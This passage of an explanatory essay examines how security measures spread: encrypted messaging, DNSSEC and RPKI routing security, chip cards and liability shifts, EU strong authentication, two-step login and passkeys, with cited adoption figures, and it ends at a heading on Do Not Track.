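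Clark and colleagues give more specific reasons why encrypting email is hard. In 2017, 3.7 billion people had 6.3 billion email accounts, spread over many unrelated providers. Software can look up a colleague's key inside one organisation almost without the user noticing, but looking up a stranger's key requires all those providers to agree on where keys are kept and who vouches for them. Email providers also need to read messages to filter spam and search old mail. Messaging apps need spam filters less because they restrict who can contact a user.

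The number of organisations involved matters more than the medium, as some email companies show. ProtonMail, for example, automatically encrypts messages between its own customers. To send an encrypted message to anyone else, a customer typically has to choose a password and give it to the recipient through another channel.

*An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'* disputes Marlinspike's argument by pointing out that the web is also an open standard and has kept developing. The developers of Matrix, an open messaging network that took its encryption algorithm from Signal, also replied to him in *on privacy versus freedom* (2020). The spread of HTTPS supports the critics, since millions of independent site owners adopted it. But a site owner who turned on HTTPS protected every visitor at once, because their browsers already supported it. A mail provider that adds end-to-end encryption can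 protect only messages to people whose software can decrypt them.

Large companies can also encrypt messages between their services if few enough of them have to agree. Apple and Google have been working together on end-to-end encryption for RCS, a newer standard for phone text messages. Meta lets other messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they sign an agreement and match its security, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

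### What users understand and want

Clark and colleagues doubt that easier software would be enough to spread encrypted email. In laboratory studies, people coped well with encrypted email when a server handled the keys, but such tools have had little impact outside the laboratory. Surveys suggest that many people are not worried about their email or do not think they need to encrypt it. Even in one activist organisation, many members thought encrypting routine messages was paranoid.

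Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues interviewed 60 people in the UK about which messaging tools they used and why (*Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, 2017). Participants cared most about whether they could reach the people they knew. Fifty said the tools they used most were the ones most of their contacts used. Participants complained about awkward features but rarely dropped a tool because of them. Some iPhone owners thought iMessage was more secure than WhatsApp, but used WhatsApp even with other iPhone owners because they did not want to use two apps.

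In the adoption model, these users got little value from encryption itself (*v*) and a lot from being on the same system as everyone else (*w*). Better software lowers the cost (*c*), but people who join a new encrypted app still have nobody to talk to on it. WhatsApp avoided this coordination problem by adding encryption to a network that people had already joined for other reasons.

Few participants could have judged the encryption anyway, which makes it a good example of hidden quality. Most did not understand what end-to-end encryption was, and 54 of the 60 thought that service providers could read all messages. Forty assumed that a tool with good call quality and reliable messages was probably also more secure. The EFF had tried to help with a scorecard that rated messaging tools on seven security properties, but participants misunderstood four of them. The other three were a published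 design, published code and a security audit, and participants counted these against a tool because they thought security depended on secrecy.

Telegram users came closest to choosing security deliberately, but got little of it. Telegram encrypts messages end to end only in a separate mode called Secret Chat, which did not work for groups. None of the Telegram users in the study used it for their one-to-one conversations. Some found switching modes a nuisance, and others forgot to switch. One woman had joined Telegram because her father recommended it as safe from eavesdropping by service providers, but she used the ordinary mode for her conversations. When she had to send someone a four-digit PIN, she sent two digits in each mode because she believed the modes used separate channels.

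The interviews are better evidence that usability is not enough for adoption than that it is unimportant, because none of the participants used PGP and the tools they discussed mostly hid the keys already. Students and school pupils also made up 40 of the 60 participants, and the researchers deliberately sought people who did not feel at risk of surveillance. A journalist with confidential sources might value encryption more.

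### Three apps with one owner

Meta owns WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and has offered end-to-end encryption differently in each.

| App | How users got encryption | State in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | On by default for everyone since 2016 | Still on |
| Messenger | Meta began turning it on by default in 2023 | On for personal chats, though not group chats |
| Instagram | Users in some regions could turn it on for one chat at a time | Withdrawn on 8 May |

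Meta said it was ending end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs because "very few people were opting in", according to Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs* (2026). The company told people who wanted encrypted chats to use WhatsApp.

Writing for the Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, Sifaoui (2026) replied in *Built to fail* that Meta's design of the feature had predictably led to low use. The EFF made the same criticism, adding that turning encryption on took four steps and that few people knew the option existed. In 2022 Meta had said it was working to make encryption the default on both Messenger and Instagram.

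Meta's critics are right that low use under these conditions is weak evidence about demand. Telegram users who cared about security also neglected an optional mode. But WhatsApp's figures do not prove high demand, because its users did not choose encryption. In both apps, the default largely determined how many people had encryption, regardless of their preferences. An opt-in feature is also easier to remove, as Sifaoui argues, because few people notice the loss.

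Low use may not have been Meta's only reason. Sifaoui points out that the company said in December 2025 that it might use people's conversations with its AI tools to target advertising, and that it could scan Instagram messages again once encryption was gone. She also notes that the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images posted without consent, took effect for platforms eleven days after the withdrawal. She does not claim that either was the cause. The law is the less likely cause, since by her account it requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours of a valid request, and a recipient can report an image even in an encrypted chat.

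Child safety gave Meta a more serious reason to hesitate. Documents from a New Mexico lawsuit showed that Meta had estimated default encryption could cut its reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children by around 65 percent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety was a large part of why Messenger's encryption took so long. He had announced the plan for private messaging in 2019, but Meta did not begin the default rollout until 2023. Encrypted messaging protects conversations from outsiders, but it can also hide abuse from people who might stop it. This potential harm to others makes encrypted messaging different from HTTPS and gives governments a reason to oppose it.

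### Apple's encrypted backups in the UK

Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups, photos and notes, so it can give the contents to the police when the law requires. Its optional Advanced Data Protection setting keeps those keys only on the customer's devices. On 21 February 2025 Apple stopped new UK users from turning it on, as MacRumors reported in *Apple's Data Encryption Changes in the UK Explained* (2025). Apple was responding to a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to keep the ability to help with investigations.

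Apple could not turn off Advanced Data Protection remotely for existing UK users, so it said it would give them a period to turn it off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. Encryption that Apple provides by default, including for iMessage and FaceTime, stayed in place. But an iCloud backup can include copies of a user's messages, and without Advanced Data Protection, Apple holds the key to those copies even though it can't read the messages in transit.

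For almost two years the government refused to confirm that the notice existed. A court filing described an order covering iCloud customers worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the government had issued another order in September, apparently limited to UK users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers, dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second one in July 2026.

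On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, the contents of which remain secret. A government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice simply required it to "maintain the ability to do so" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). New users in the UK still could not turn on the setting two days after the ruling, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

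The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), wrote that the parties were aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act does not allow the government to regulate the security and privacy services a company offers its customers. If the tribunal rules against Apple on that point, the government could try to use the same power against encryption that is on by default.

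## Securing internet names and routes

To reach the right computer, encrypted pages and messages depend on two systems that most users never see. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address, and routing carries the data to that address through an internet of about 88,000 separate networks. Both systems grew out of an early internet that *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes as a small, closed network of trusted users, and both accept false information unless somebody adds a check. The checks are digital signatures, which DNSSEC adds to names and RPKI adds to routes.

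### Forged names

A phone or laptop relies on a resolver, a server usually run by the user's internet provider, to look up names. To find www.example.com, the resolver queries the root servers for the location of .com, the .com servers for the location of example.com, and example.com's own servers for the address. It stores the answer for a while in case other users need it. An attacker who gets a forged answer to the resolver before the real one arrives can send all those users to the wrong machine.

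With DNSSEC, whoever runs example.com's name servers signs its records and publishes the public key. The registry, the organisation that runs .com, publishes a signed fingerprint of that key, called a DS record. The root does the same for .com. A resolver that holds the root's public key can follow these signatures down to the address and reject a forgery. If example.com's DS record is missing, the resolver can't verify example.com's signatures.

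For DNSSEC to work, the operator of the name servers has to sign the records, the registrar that sold the name has to pass the key's fingerprint (the DS record) to the registry, and the resolver's operator has to turn on checking. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, describes much of this work as manual and error-prone. A wrong DS record can make a site unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, until the stored copies expire. Such errors are uncommon; in the Dutch domain, .nl, the share of signed names with errors fell from 0.48 percent in late 2012 to 0.21 percent in early 2014, according to SIDN Labs' *XXL detection of DNSSEC validation errors*. But an outage harms the site's owner, while the protection goes mainly to visitors. HTTPS also makes DNSSEC less valuable, because an impostor without a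 valid certificate already triggers a browser warning.

### Hijacked routes

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can deliver to, and the neighbours pass this on. BGP has no built-in way to check whether a network is entitled to the addresses it announces. A network can therefore divert somebody else's traffic by announcing their block, deliberately or through a typing mistake.

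With RPKI, the holder of a block signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names the network allowed to announce the block and limits how finely that network may divide it. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* explains that an announcement is valid if it matches a ROA and invalid if it conflicts with one. Networks that check ROAs drop invalid announcements. If no ROA covers the block, they accept the announcement as they would without RPKI.

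Signing takes little effort, but mistakes can be serious. A misconfigured ROA once took North Korea's small internet offline, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Operators worry more about checking, because it might make them drop legitimate traffic that customers pay them to carry. The benefits are split between the address holder, whose services fail when someone hijacks its routes, and everyone trying to reach it.

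RPKI checks only a route's stated origin. In August 2022 an attacker announced Amazon addresses that served Celer, a cryptocurrency service, and listed one of Amazon's network numbers as the origin. The announcement matched Amazon's ROA, so networks that checked it found it valid. The attacker stole about $235,000.

### Signing and checking today

The table gives recent adoption figures. The general DNSSEC figures come from APNIC's article on automation, and the figure for generic domains (.com, .org and similar) comes from Whisper Security's *State of DNSSEC*. The February RPKI figures come from APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), and the June figure comes from Ipregistry.

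| System | Signing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | 7% of domain names (2025); 4.7% in generic domains (December 2025) | 36% of users' lookups (2025) |
| RPKI | 60.3% of IPv4 routes (February 2026); 67.4% of all routes (June 2026) | 26.6% of measurement points (February 2026) |

Checking is more widespread than signing for names and less widespread for routes, and either gap wastes effort. Cloudflare runs a public resolver that checks signatures, but TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* reports that only 10.36 percent of the queries the resolver received in September 2026 were for signed names, so it had nothing to check for the rest. With routes, a ROA protects its owner only if networks between the owner and the attacker drop invalid announcements. Ipregistry cites research in which 12.3 percent of networks had full protection and 36.2 percent did not check at all.

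Operators cannot yet reject everything unsigned, because doing so would cut off most names and about a third of routes. Neither system has an equivalent of the browser warnings that pushed website owners towards HTTPS.

### When secure routing pays for early adopters

Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, simulated how secure routing might spread. In their model, routers prefer the shortest path. Suppose a network is three steps from the real owner of an address block and two steps from an attacker. If either the owner or the network has not adopted the secure protocol, the attacker can claim to own the block, and the network will choose the false route because it is shorter. If both have adopted it, the attacker can only pretend to be the owner's neighbour. This makes the false route three steps long, so it is no longer shorter and the attack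 fails. An attacker only one step away would still succeed, because its false route would be two steps long.

The researchers ran this calculation over a map of the internet's networks. In the simulation, a network adopted the protocol if the extra share of its traffic protected from a single attacker exceeded a fixed threshold, which represented the cost of adopting. Each new adopter raised the benefit for others, and the simulation continued until no more networks would adopt. In one run, which began with the 25 best-connected networks as adopters, the tipping point was a threshold of 2.3 percent. Every network eventually adopted the protocol when the threshold was 2 percent, but hardly any did when it was 3 percent.

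The choice of first adopters mattered more than their number. Adoption could spread despite much higher costs when it started with those 25 networks than when it started with all US government institutions or all US educational institutions, although those groups were at least ten times larger. The best-connected networks carry most of the traffic, so protecting them makes adoption more worthwhile for many others. This suggests that requiring a government's own agencies to adopt is a weak way to start.

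The model also produced a prediction that looks wrong in hindsight. In the model, checking only the origin of a route gave networks the least reason to adopt, because it protected the least traffic. Signing the whole path could spread even if it cost roughly ten times as much, provided attackers could see only the routing messages sent to them. In practice, origin checks spread, while BGPsec, which signs every step of the path, has been a standard since 2017 and remains "essentially undeployed", in the words of a RIPE Labs paper that Ipregistry quotes. The model measured each scheme's benefits but left the costs open, and BGPsec's costs were too high. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that they could not convert their tipping point into money.

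They also treated adoption as a single decision, with the same cost per unit of traffic for every network, which helps explain why their networks adopted all at once or hardly at all. Real networks can sign their own routes first and start checking other networks' routes later. The paper recommended designing protocols in stages like this, so that the benefits of each stage justify its cost. The next stage for RPKI is ASPA, in which a network signs a list of its upstream providers so that others can detect some false paths. About 2.54 percent of networks had published such a list by late July 2026.

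### Why RPKI moved faster

Part of the explanation is that fewer organisations have to act to sign routes. China's signed share of routes rose from 4 to 81 percent between April and July 2026, as its national registry published ROAs for the main carriers. A single ROA for China Mobile's backbone grew from 69 entries to 19,975. There are 159.4 million .com names, but a few companies manage most names too. In the Netherlands, the 25 largest registrars handle 83 percent of .nl names, according to the 2025 annual report of SIDN, the .nl registry. Such companies could sign millions of names quickly if they had a reason to.

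The position of those few organisations probably matters more. When a large transit network, which carries traffic between other networks, drops an invalid route, it also stops passing that route on. This protects networks that do no checking themselves. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because so many major networks reject them. An address holder who signs today therefore gets substantial protection straight away. In terms of the adoption model, a few central networks have already met the threshold. By contrast, a resolver that checks DNSSEC protects only its own users, even if it has many. When KPN, a Dutch provider, turned on DNSSEC checking, it covered 30 to 40 percent of the country's internet users at once.

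Simpler tools also helped. AFRINIC's *NRO RPKI Program 2025 in review* describes the web portals that the five regional address registries offer for creating ROAs. APNIC says operators sign first because the risk is low and the tools are well established. DNSSEC is also getting easier because several national domains, including the Swiss and Czech ones, now update DS records automatically, much as Let's Encrypt automates certificates. Generic domains such as .com need approval for this from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, and did not have it as of February 2026.

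Visible incidents explain less of the difference, since both systems had them. DNSSEC deployment began to grow quickly after the researcher Dan Kaminsky publicised a serious weakness in DNS in 2008, yet most names still have no signatures. The evidence for peer pressure is mixed. China Telecom joined MANRS, an industry programme for better routing practice, in late 2020, and Kentik reports no major leak by a Chinese carrier since. But Chinese networks signed almost none of their routes for another five years. In Indonesia, by contrast, the share of routes that were signed rose from 66 to 90 percent in 2025, which APNIC's *Three of the best* (2025) attributes to "coordinated technical action".

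Governments have also paid attention to DNSSEC, with uneven results. APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018) reported that the Dutch public sector had signed most of its names, while banks had almost completely ignored DNSSEC. In the United States, *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* found DNSSEC on fewer than 10 percent of the .gov names used by emergency-alert authorities, despite a mandate. The evidence best supports central filtering and easy signing as explanations, although nobody has measured how much each contributed.

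### Discounts for signed names

A few national registries tried paying registrars to sign names with DNSSEC. SIDN, the Dutch registry, gave registrars €0.20 a year for each signed name, according to slides published by eco, a German internet industry association. A registrar with 1,000 signed names could earn €200 a year, hardly enough to pay for the work, but one with 250,000 could earn €50,000. Sweden's .se registry had a similar scheme.

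*DNSSEC Operational Practices* (Van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) presented a comparison with .com, which had no discount, using figures for 31 July 2017. Large operators are those that together run 80 percent of the names in each domain.

| Domain | Signed share, all names | Large operators | Small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| .nl (discount) | 52.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| .se (discount) | 51.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |
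| .com (no discount) | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Around the same time, the Dutch government also told public bodies to use DNSSEC or explain why not, and PowerDNS, a widely used name-server program, began to support it. Those changes reached small operators too, but few of them signed their domains. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since large operators in .com signed no more than small ones.

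Companies active in several domains provide even stronger evidence. Operators with many signed names in .nl and .se also signed names in .com, .net and .org, but left out the DS record for about half of them, which made those signatures useless. IETF's *Measuring the quality of DNSSEC deployment* reproduces an extreme case from a study by Chung and colleagues. Loopia, a Swedish hosting company, had signed more than 131,000 names in the three generic domains, but only one had a DS record, and it was wrong. The Dutch and Swedish registries tested signed names every day, including their DS records, while nobody was paying Loopia to add correct DS records in .com.

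SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* concludes that DNSSEC spreads little without a discount. SIDN has an interest in saying so, and signed names in .com did rise from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023, according to APNIC Labs. That was still only 4.3 percent of .com, compared with about 60 percent of .nl. SIDN repeated the experiment in 2025 with security.txt, a file that lists where researchers can report security flaws. After SIDN began paying registrars for it, the share of .nl websites with a valid file rose from 2.8 to 12.9 percent in a year, while use of the other standards SIDN promotes stayed about the same.

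A temporary discount may be enough. Norway's registry offered 10 percent off for two years, with the last bonus in December 2017. More than half of Norwegian names were still signed in July 2026, according to Norid's *Domain name security*. Most of the signed names are with a few large registrars that sign by default. Domeneshop had signed 90 percent of its names, while Webhuset, another of the ten largest, had signed 1.4 percent. Setting up the system is probably most of the cost, so a registrar that has automated signing saves little by stopping.

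The discounts did not lead operators to follow good practice beyond what the registries tested. Most large operators used 1,024-bit signing keys, which US government guidance recommended replacing every 90 days because keys of that length are only borderline secure. Large operators failed to follow the guidance on key replacement for 92 percent of their signed names in .nl and 94 percent in .se, compared with 61 and 57 percent for small operators. Most of the keys that failed did not change during the 14 to 18 months of the study. Large operators did much better on key length and choice of algorithm, which they could set once. Changing keys is complicated, a mistake can take customers offline, and operators did not have to change keys to get the discount.

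Van Rijswijk-Deij suggested tightening the conditions, but also avoiding the problem by switching to elliptic-curve keys such as P-256, which experts then expected to last 30 years or more. By December 2025, P-256 protected 3.9 million names in generic domains, or 39 percent of those signed. Google told certificate authorities to abandon the same curve in December 2026. If the doubts about it are right, the operators of those names will soon need to change their keys after all.

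## Chip payment cards and two-step login

Chip cards and two-step login both check identity. A chip shows that a payment card is genuine, and a second login step makes it more likely that whoever typed the password owns the account. The Dutch and Swedish registries paid companies to sign domain names, whereas card networks got chip readers into American shops by making the shops pay for fraud that a chip would have prevented. Some large websites went further and required users to have a second login step.

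### Disputed cash withdrawals

In the early 1990s Ross Anderson compared how British and American banks treated customers who reported cash machine withdrawals they knew nothing about. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud, while British banks could often leave the customer with the loss. British banks insisted their systems were never at fault, and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

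The technology was similar in Britain and America, but Britain had higher fraud losses per person. Anderson argued that American banks took more care because each fraud cost them money. Some customers make false claims when banks have to pay, but these claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

The comparison covers only two countries, and crime may have differed between them for other reasons. But a bank that denies a fraud happened is unlikely to count it, so the British total was probably too low. Lippard (2007) reports in *The economics of information security* that Britain later reversed its rule.

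### Why American shops had no chip readers

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment. As Kahn Litwin's *EMV Compliance* explains, a thief who reads the stripe can write the data to another card, and a terminal can't tell the copy from the original. A chip holds a secret key that never leaves it, and uses the key to produce a new code for each payment. A thief who records one code can't reuse it, which makes chip cards "virtually impossible to counterfeit", in the words of Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*. (EMV, the name of the chip standard, stands for Europay, Mastercard and Visa.)

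Chip cards kept their magnetic stripes so that older terminals could still read them. A copied stripe therefore still worked in any shop without a chip reader. To prevent this, the bank had to put a chip on the card and the shop had to buy a new terminal, which cost around $1,000.

American banks had good reason to want chip payments because, according to Visa, they had always borne the full cost of counterfeit fraud in shops. But they could not replace the shops' terminals, and the shops lost nothing when somebody paid with a copied card. The rule that had made American banks careful about their own cash machines therefore did much less for shop payments. In 2013, only 14 percent of American terminals could read a chip, according to Doctor of Credit's *October 1st EMV Chip Liability Shift Explained*.

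### The liability shift of October 2015

Visa announced in 2011 that if a bank or merchant lacked chip technology, it would have to pay for the resulting counterfeit fraud in shops. By 2015, all four big American card networks had set 1 October 2015 as the start date for this rule, which they imposed through their contracts with banks and merchants. EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* states that the change "is not a mandate". A shop could keep its old terminal without penalty if it was willing to pay for the fraud. Fuel pumps had two more years. FinTech Futures' *Visa Sticking to October EMV Liability Shift* (2015) reported that Visa kept to its date although several merchant groups had asked for a general delay.

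| Card | Shop's terminal | Who pays for a counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | The bank, as before |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | The bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | The shop, through the bank that handles its payments |
| Chip | Reads chips | The bank, but counterfeiting is now very hard |

A bank that issued chip cards could now avoid the loss at any shop with an old terminal. Each new chip card gave shops more reason to buy a reader. The rule thus addressed both sides of a coordination problem, since chips and readers are useless without each other.

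Visa's figures show how quickly card issuers and merchants moved. The number of Visa chip cards rose from about 160 million in October 2015 to more than 363 million a year later and eventually to 509 million. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that 392,000 merchant locations took chip cards when the migration began. *Americans Have Had Chip Cards for a Year* put the number at nearly 1.5 million a year after the shift, and the number later passed 3.5 million, or about 75 percent of storefronts. If 3.5 million locations were 75 percent of the total, only about 8 percent were ready at the start and about a third a year later. Four years' notice had apparently persuaded few merchants to upgrade, and most did so only after they became liable for the losses.

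According to Visa's *EMV Migration*, counterfeits made up 69 percent of fraud on Visa cards in shops in 2015. Visa also reports that counterfeit fraud at merchants with working chip readers was 47 percent lower in May 2016 than a year earlier. The national fall was probably smaller at that point, because this figure leaves out shops that had not upgraded, where criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes.

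Shops that sold little that counterfeiters wanted had less reason to upgrade. A $1,000 terminal that lasts five years pays for itself only if it prevents more than $200 of fraud a year, and a café may never lose that much. The networks also softened the rule. From July 2016 Visa stopped banks from passing on frauds of less than $25 to merchants, and from October it let them pass on at most ten per card. Visa estimated that these limits, which ran until April 2018, would remove 40 percent of merchants' counterfeit claims but only 15 percent of their losses, according to The Fraud Practice's *Visa and American Express Temporarily Ease EMV Chargeback Liability for Merchants*.

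A chip doesn't protect an online purchase, where the customer types in the card number instead of using a terminal. A criminal who can no longer use stolen card details in shops can still use them on websites, so counterfeiting can fall without an equal fall in total card fraud. *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection* (2020) describes a steady increase in online card fraud, especially through phishing. Some of the increase would have happened anyway as people bought more online, so it is hard to tell how much fraud the chips moved from shops to websites.

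### Europe's legal duty to authenticate payments

Card networks already had a system for checking online buyers, 3-D Secure, but early versions made people register and remember another password. In the second version, which the networks designed in 2016, the bank that issued the card assesses the risk of each purchase from details such as the buyer's browser settings, and asks for proof of identity only if it looks risky.

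The EU's second Payment Services Directive made such checks a legal requirement. Under its rule on "strong customer authentication", customers must give two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone or card; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The rule covers online access to payment accounts and most electronic payments, with exemptions. It took effect for bank transfers in September 2019 and for cards at the end of 2020, after long delays.

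Fraud is 70 to 80 percent lower on online card payments with strong authentication than on those without it, according to the European Commission's *Review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023). In a joint report, the EU's banking regulator and the European Central Bank said card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication (EBA, 2025). Both comparisons are observational, and payments abroad were probably riskier before the rule too. But the differences are large enough that strong authentication very likely explains part of them.

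The Commission's contractor estimated the one-off cost of introducing strong authentication at over €5 billion and the resulting reduction in fraud at almost €1 billion a year. On those figures, the requirement takes more than five years to pay for itself, without counting any lost sales.

Most estimates of lost sales come from companies with an interest in the answer. Before the rule applied, Stripe, a payments company, publicised a study it had commissioned, which forecast that Europe would lose €57 billion in economic activity (*SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe*). In August 2021, CMSPI, a consultancy that advises retailers on payments, found that 26 percent of checks failed on average, putting more than €82 billion of annual sales at risk (reported by Rolfe in *EU failure average of 26% leads to e-commerce losses of €82 billion*). The EMA (2022), a trade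 body for electronic money companies, cited Mastercard data from early 2021 in which about 22 percent of card payments in browsers, and up to 53 percent in apps, failed at the extra step.

A failed payment isn't necessarily a lost sale, because the customer may try again or use another card, and some of the people who fail are fraudsters. Online shops were also losing sales before the rule because banks wrongly declined genuine customers. CMSPI itself put that loss at over €20 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA Economic Impact Assessment*.

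The problem seems to have shrunk as people got used to the checks. Forter (2026), which sells fraud-prevention software, describes a clothing retailer that raised the share of its payments exempt from authentication from 2.5 to 93 percent. The share of purchases customers completed rose by only 1.7 percent. If the check had still been driving away a quarter of buyers, removing it from nearly every purchase should have raised that share far more. Forter chose this single example, but it would have wanted to show a large gain.

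Stripe's research also suggests why not all shops introduced strong checks voluntarily. It found that 52 percent of online shoppers who abandon a purchase go on to buy from a competitor. A shop that added a check when its competitors had not could lose those customers, whereas a legal requirement imposes the same inconvenience on customers of its European competitors.

Criminals have adapted by targeting exempt payments and by tricking people into approving transfers. A second proof of identity can't stop those transfers, because the real customer is the one approving them. The total value of payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it stayed at around 0.002 percent of all payments by value.

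Who pays for fraud matters here, as in Anderson's comparison. Customers bore about 85 percent of losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, mainly because the directive's right to a refund covers payments they did not authorise but generally not scams. In 2023 the Commission proposed refunds for some scams, such as those in which a fraudster poses as the customer's bank. It rejected a general right to refunds because customers might become careless.

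### Two-step login by choice and by requirement

Two-step login requires a second proof after the password, such as a code from an app or a tap on a phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, began offering it in 2013 (Dark Reading, *GitHub to Developers*). Nine years later, only about 16.5 percent of active users had turned it on (GitHub, *Software security starts with the developer*). At npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages, the share was 6.44 percent.

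These users are mostly programmers, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason. Developers have to put up with the second step themselves, while much of the harm from a hijacked account falls on other people. An attacker who takes over a popular package's account can insert malicious code into software that many others use. This had already happened at npm in 2021, through accounts without two-step login.

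In 2022 GitHub announced that it would require two-step login from everyone who contributes code. It began in March 2023 with the users whose accounts could do the most damage. Nearly 95 percent of the contributors required to enroll that year did so, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). The number of active contributors with two-step login rose by only 54 percent, because many were not yet required to enroll.

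Requests for help with two-step login fell by a third, although GitHub had expected more of them. It had first redesigned the set-up process, and 28 days after set-up it asked users to check that their second step still worked. That check let a quarter of users fix a mistake or replace a lost device before they were locked out. GitHub's results are good evidence that a gatekeeper can impose a security step without much disruption. They don't show how many attacks the requirement prevented, because they count enrolments rather than hijacked accounts.

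In 2021 Google began automatically turning on two-step login for users who had not asked for it, usually with a tap on the phone as the second step. By February 2022 it had enrolled over 150 million people this way and required more than 2 million YouTube creators to use two-step login. In *Making you safer with 2SV*, Kim (2022) reported a 50 percent decrease in hijacked accounts "among those users".

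Kim, a director at Google, does not say what the decrease is measured against. SC Magazine's *Google mandatory two-step verification cut compromises in half* describes it as a comparison with accounts that Google had not enrolled. If so, some of the difference may be due to which accounts Google picked. Inactive accounts with old, reused passwords, for example, would be easier to hijack and harder to enrol. The number of people enrolled is more certain.

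### Passkeys

Many kinds of two-step login still fail against a fake login page, because a victim who types in a password will often type in the code too. Passkeys avoid this. The user's phone or computer creates a pair of linked keys for one website, gives the site the public key and keeps the private one. At login, the site sends a random number. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The device uses that key only for that site, so a fake page gets nothing it can use.

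A website can ask for a passkey only through the browser, and the browser needs the phone or computer to store the key and check the user's fingerprint. Websites therefore had little reason to offer passkeys until most visitors' devices supported them, and device makers gained little from supporting passkeys while few websites offered them. Many people also own devices from several makers, and a passkey that works on their iPhone but not their Windows laptop is a poor replacement for a password. Shamas (2026) of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, recalls that in 2016 there were just over 100 certified products and few devices or browsers supported the standard. The Alliance reports that by October 2025, 93 percent of accounts at nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could use passkeys.

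Use has grown more slowly than availability. The table draws on two FIDO Alliance publications. The *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) covers the same nine companies, and *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) includes surveys of 11,000 consumers and 1,400 managers. The figure for Google comes from Dashlane (2026), which makes a password manager.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys in use worldwide | 5 billion (estimate, May 2026) | FIDO Alliance |
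| Consumers who say they have enabled one | 75% (April 2026) | FIDO Alliance |
| Consumers who say they use them most of the time or whenever possible | 49% (April 2026) | FIDO Alliance |
| Accounts with a passkey, nine companies | 36% (October 2025) | FIDO Alliance |
| Sign-ins with a passkey, nine companies | 26% (October 2025) | FIDO Alliance |
| Sign-ins with a passkey, Google | Under 30% (October 2026) | Dashlane |
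| Organisations where passkeys are the main staff login | 30% (April 2026) | FIDO Alliance |

The FIDO Alliance exists to promote passkeys, and people in surveys may confuse a passkey with unlocking an app by fingerprint, so the sign-in records are more reliable than the survey answers. They also show less passkey use. Even specialists are slow to switch. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by Yubico and Okta, which both sell login products. In it, 87 percent of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43 percent still logged in to work with passwords.

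Passkeys have a commercial advantage that earlier security steps lacked. At the nine companies, 93 percent of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63 percent for other methods, and passkey sign-ins took 73 percent less time. Some of this difference may arise because people who set up passkeys are already better at logging in. Still, a shop that loses customers over forgotten passwords has a reason to offer passkeys even if security is not a concern. Governments are adding them too. In September 2026, the UK began offering passkeys to the more than 23 million users of its GOV.UK One Login service (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

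Most sites that offer passkeys still accept passwords, so an attacker can ignore the passkey and steal the password, much as a counterfeiter could ignore a card's chip and copy its stripe. A site gets the full protection only when it stops accepting passwords. If the nine companies had done that in October 2025, they would have locked out the owners of nearly two thirds of their accounts until those owners set up a passkey.

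## Requests not to be tracked online

A website that stops tracking its visitors usually loses money, whereas a shop that offers passkeys may keep more of its customers. Advertisers pay more to reach people whose interests they know, so websites include code from advertising companies, which can recognise the same browser on thousands of other sites. The protective feature here is that companies stop this tracking when a visitor asks. The adopter, either the website or the advertising company, bears the cost.

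People have had three ways to make nearly the same request not to be tracked. Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, was a browser signal that companies were free to ignore. In 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency began asking iPhone users in a prompt whether an app could track them, and Apple enforced their answers. Global Privacy Control, which a coalition of privacy groups, browser makers and newspapers proposed in 2020, is also a browser signal, but California law requires companies to honour it.

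### Do Not Track

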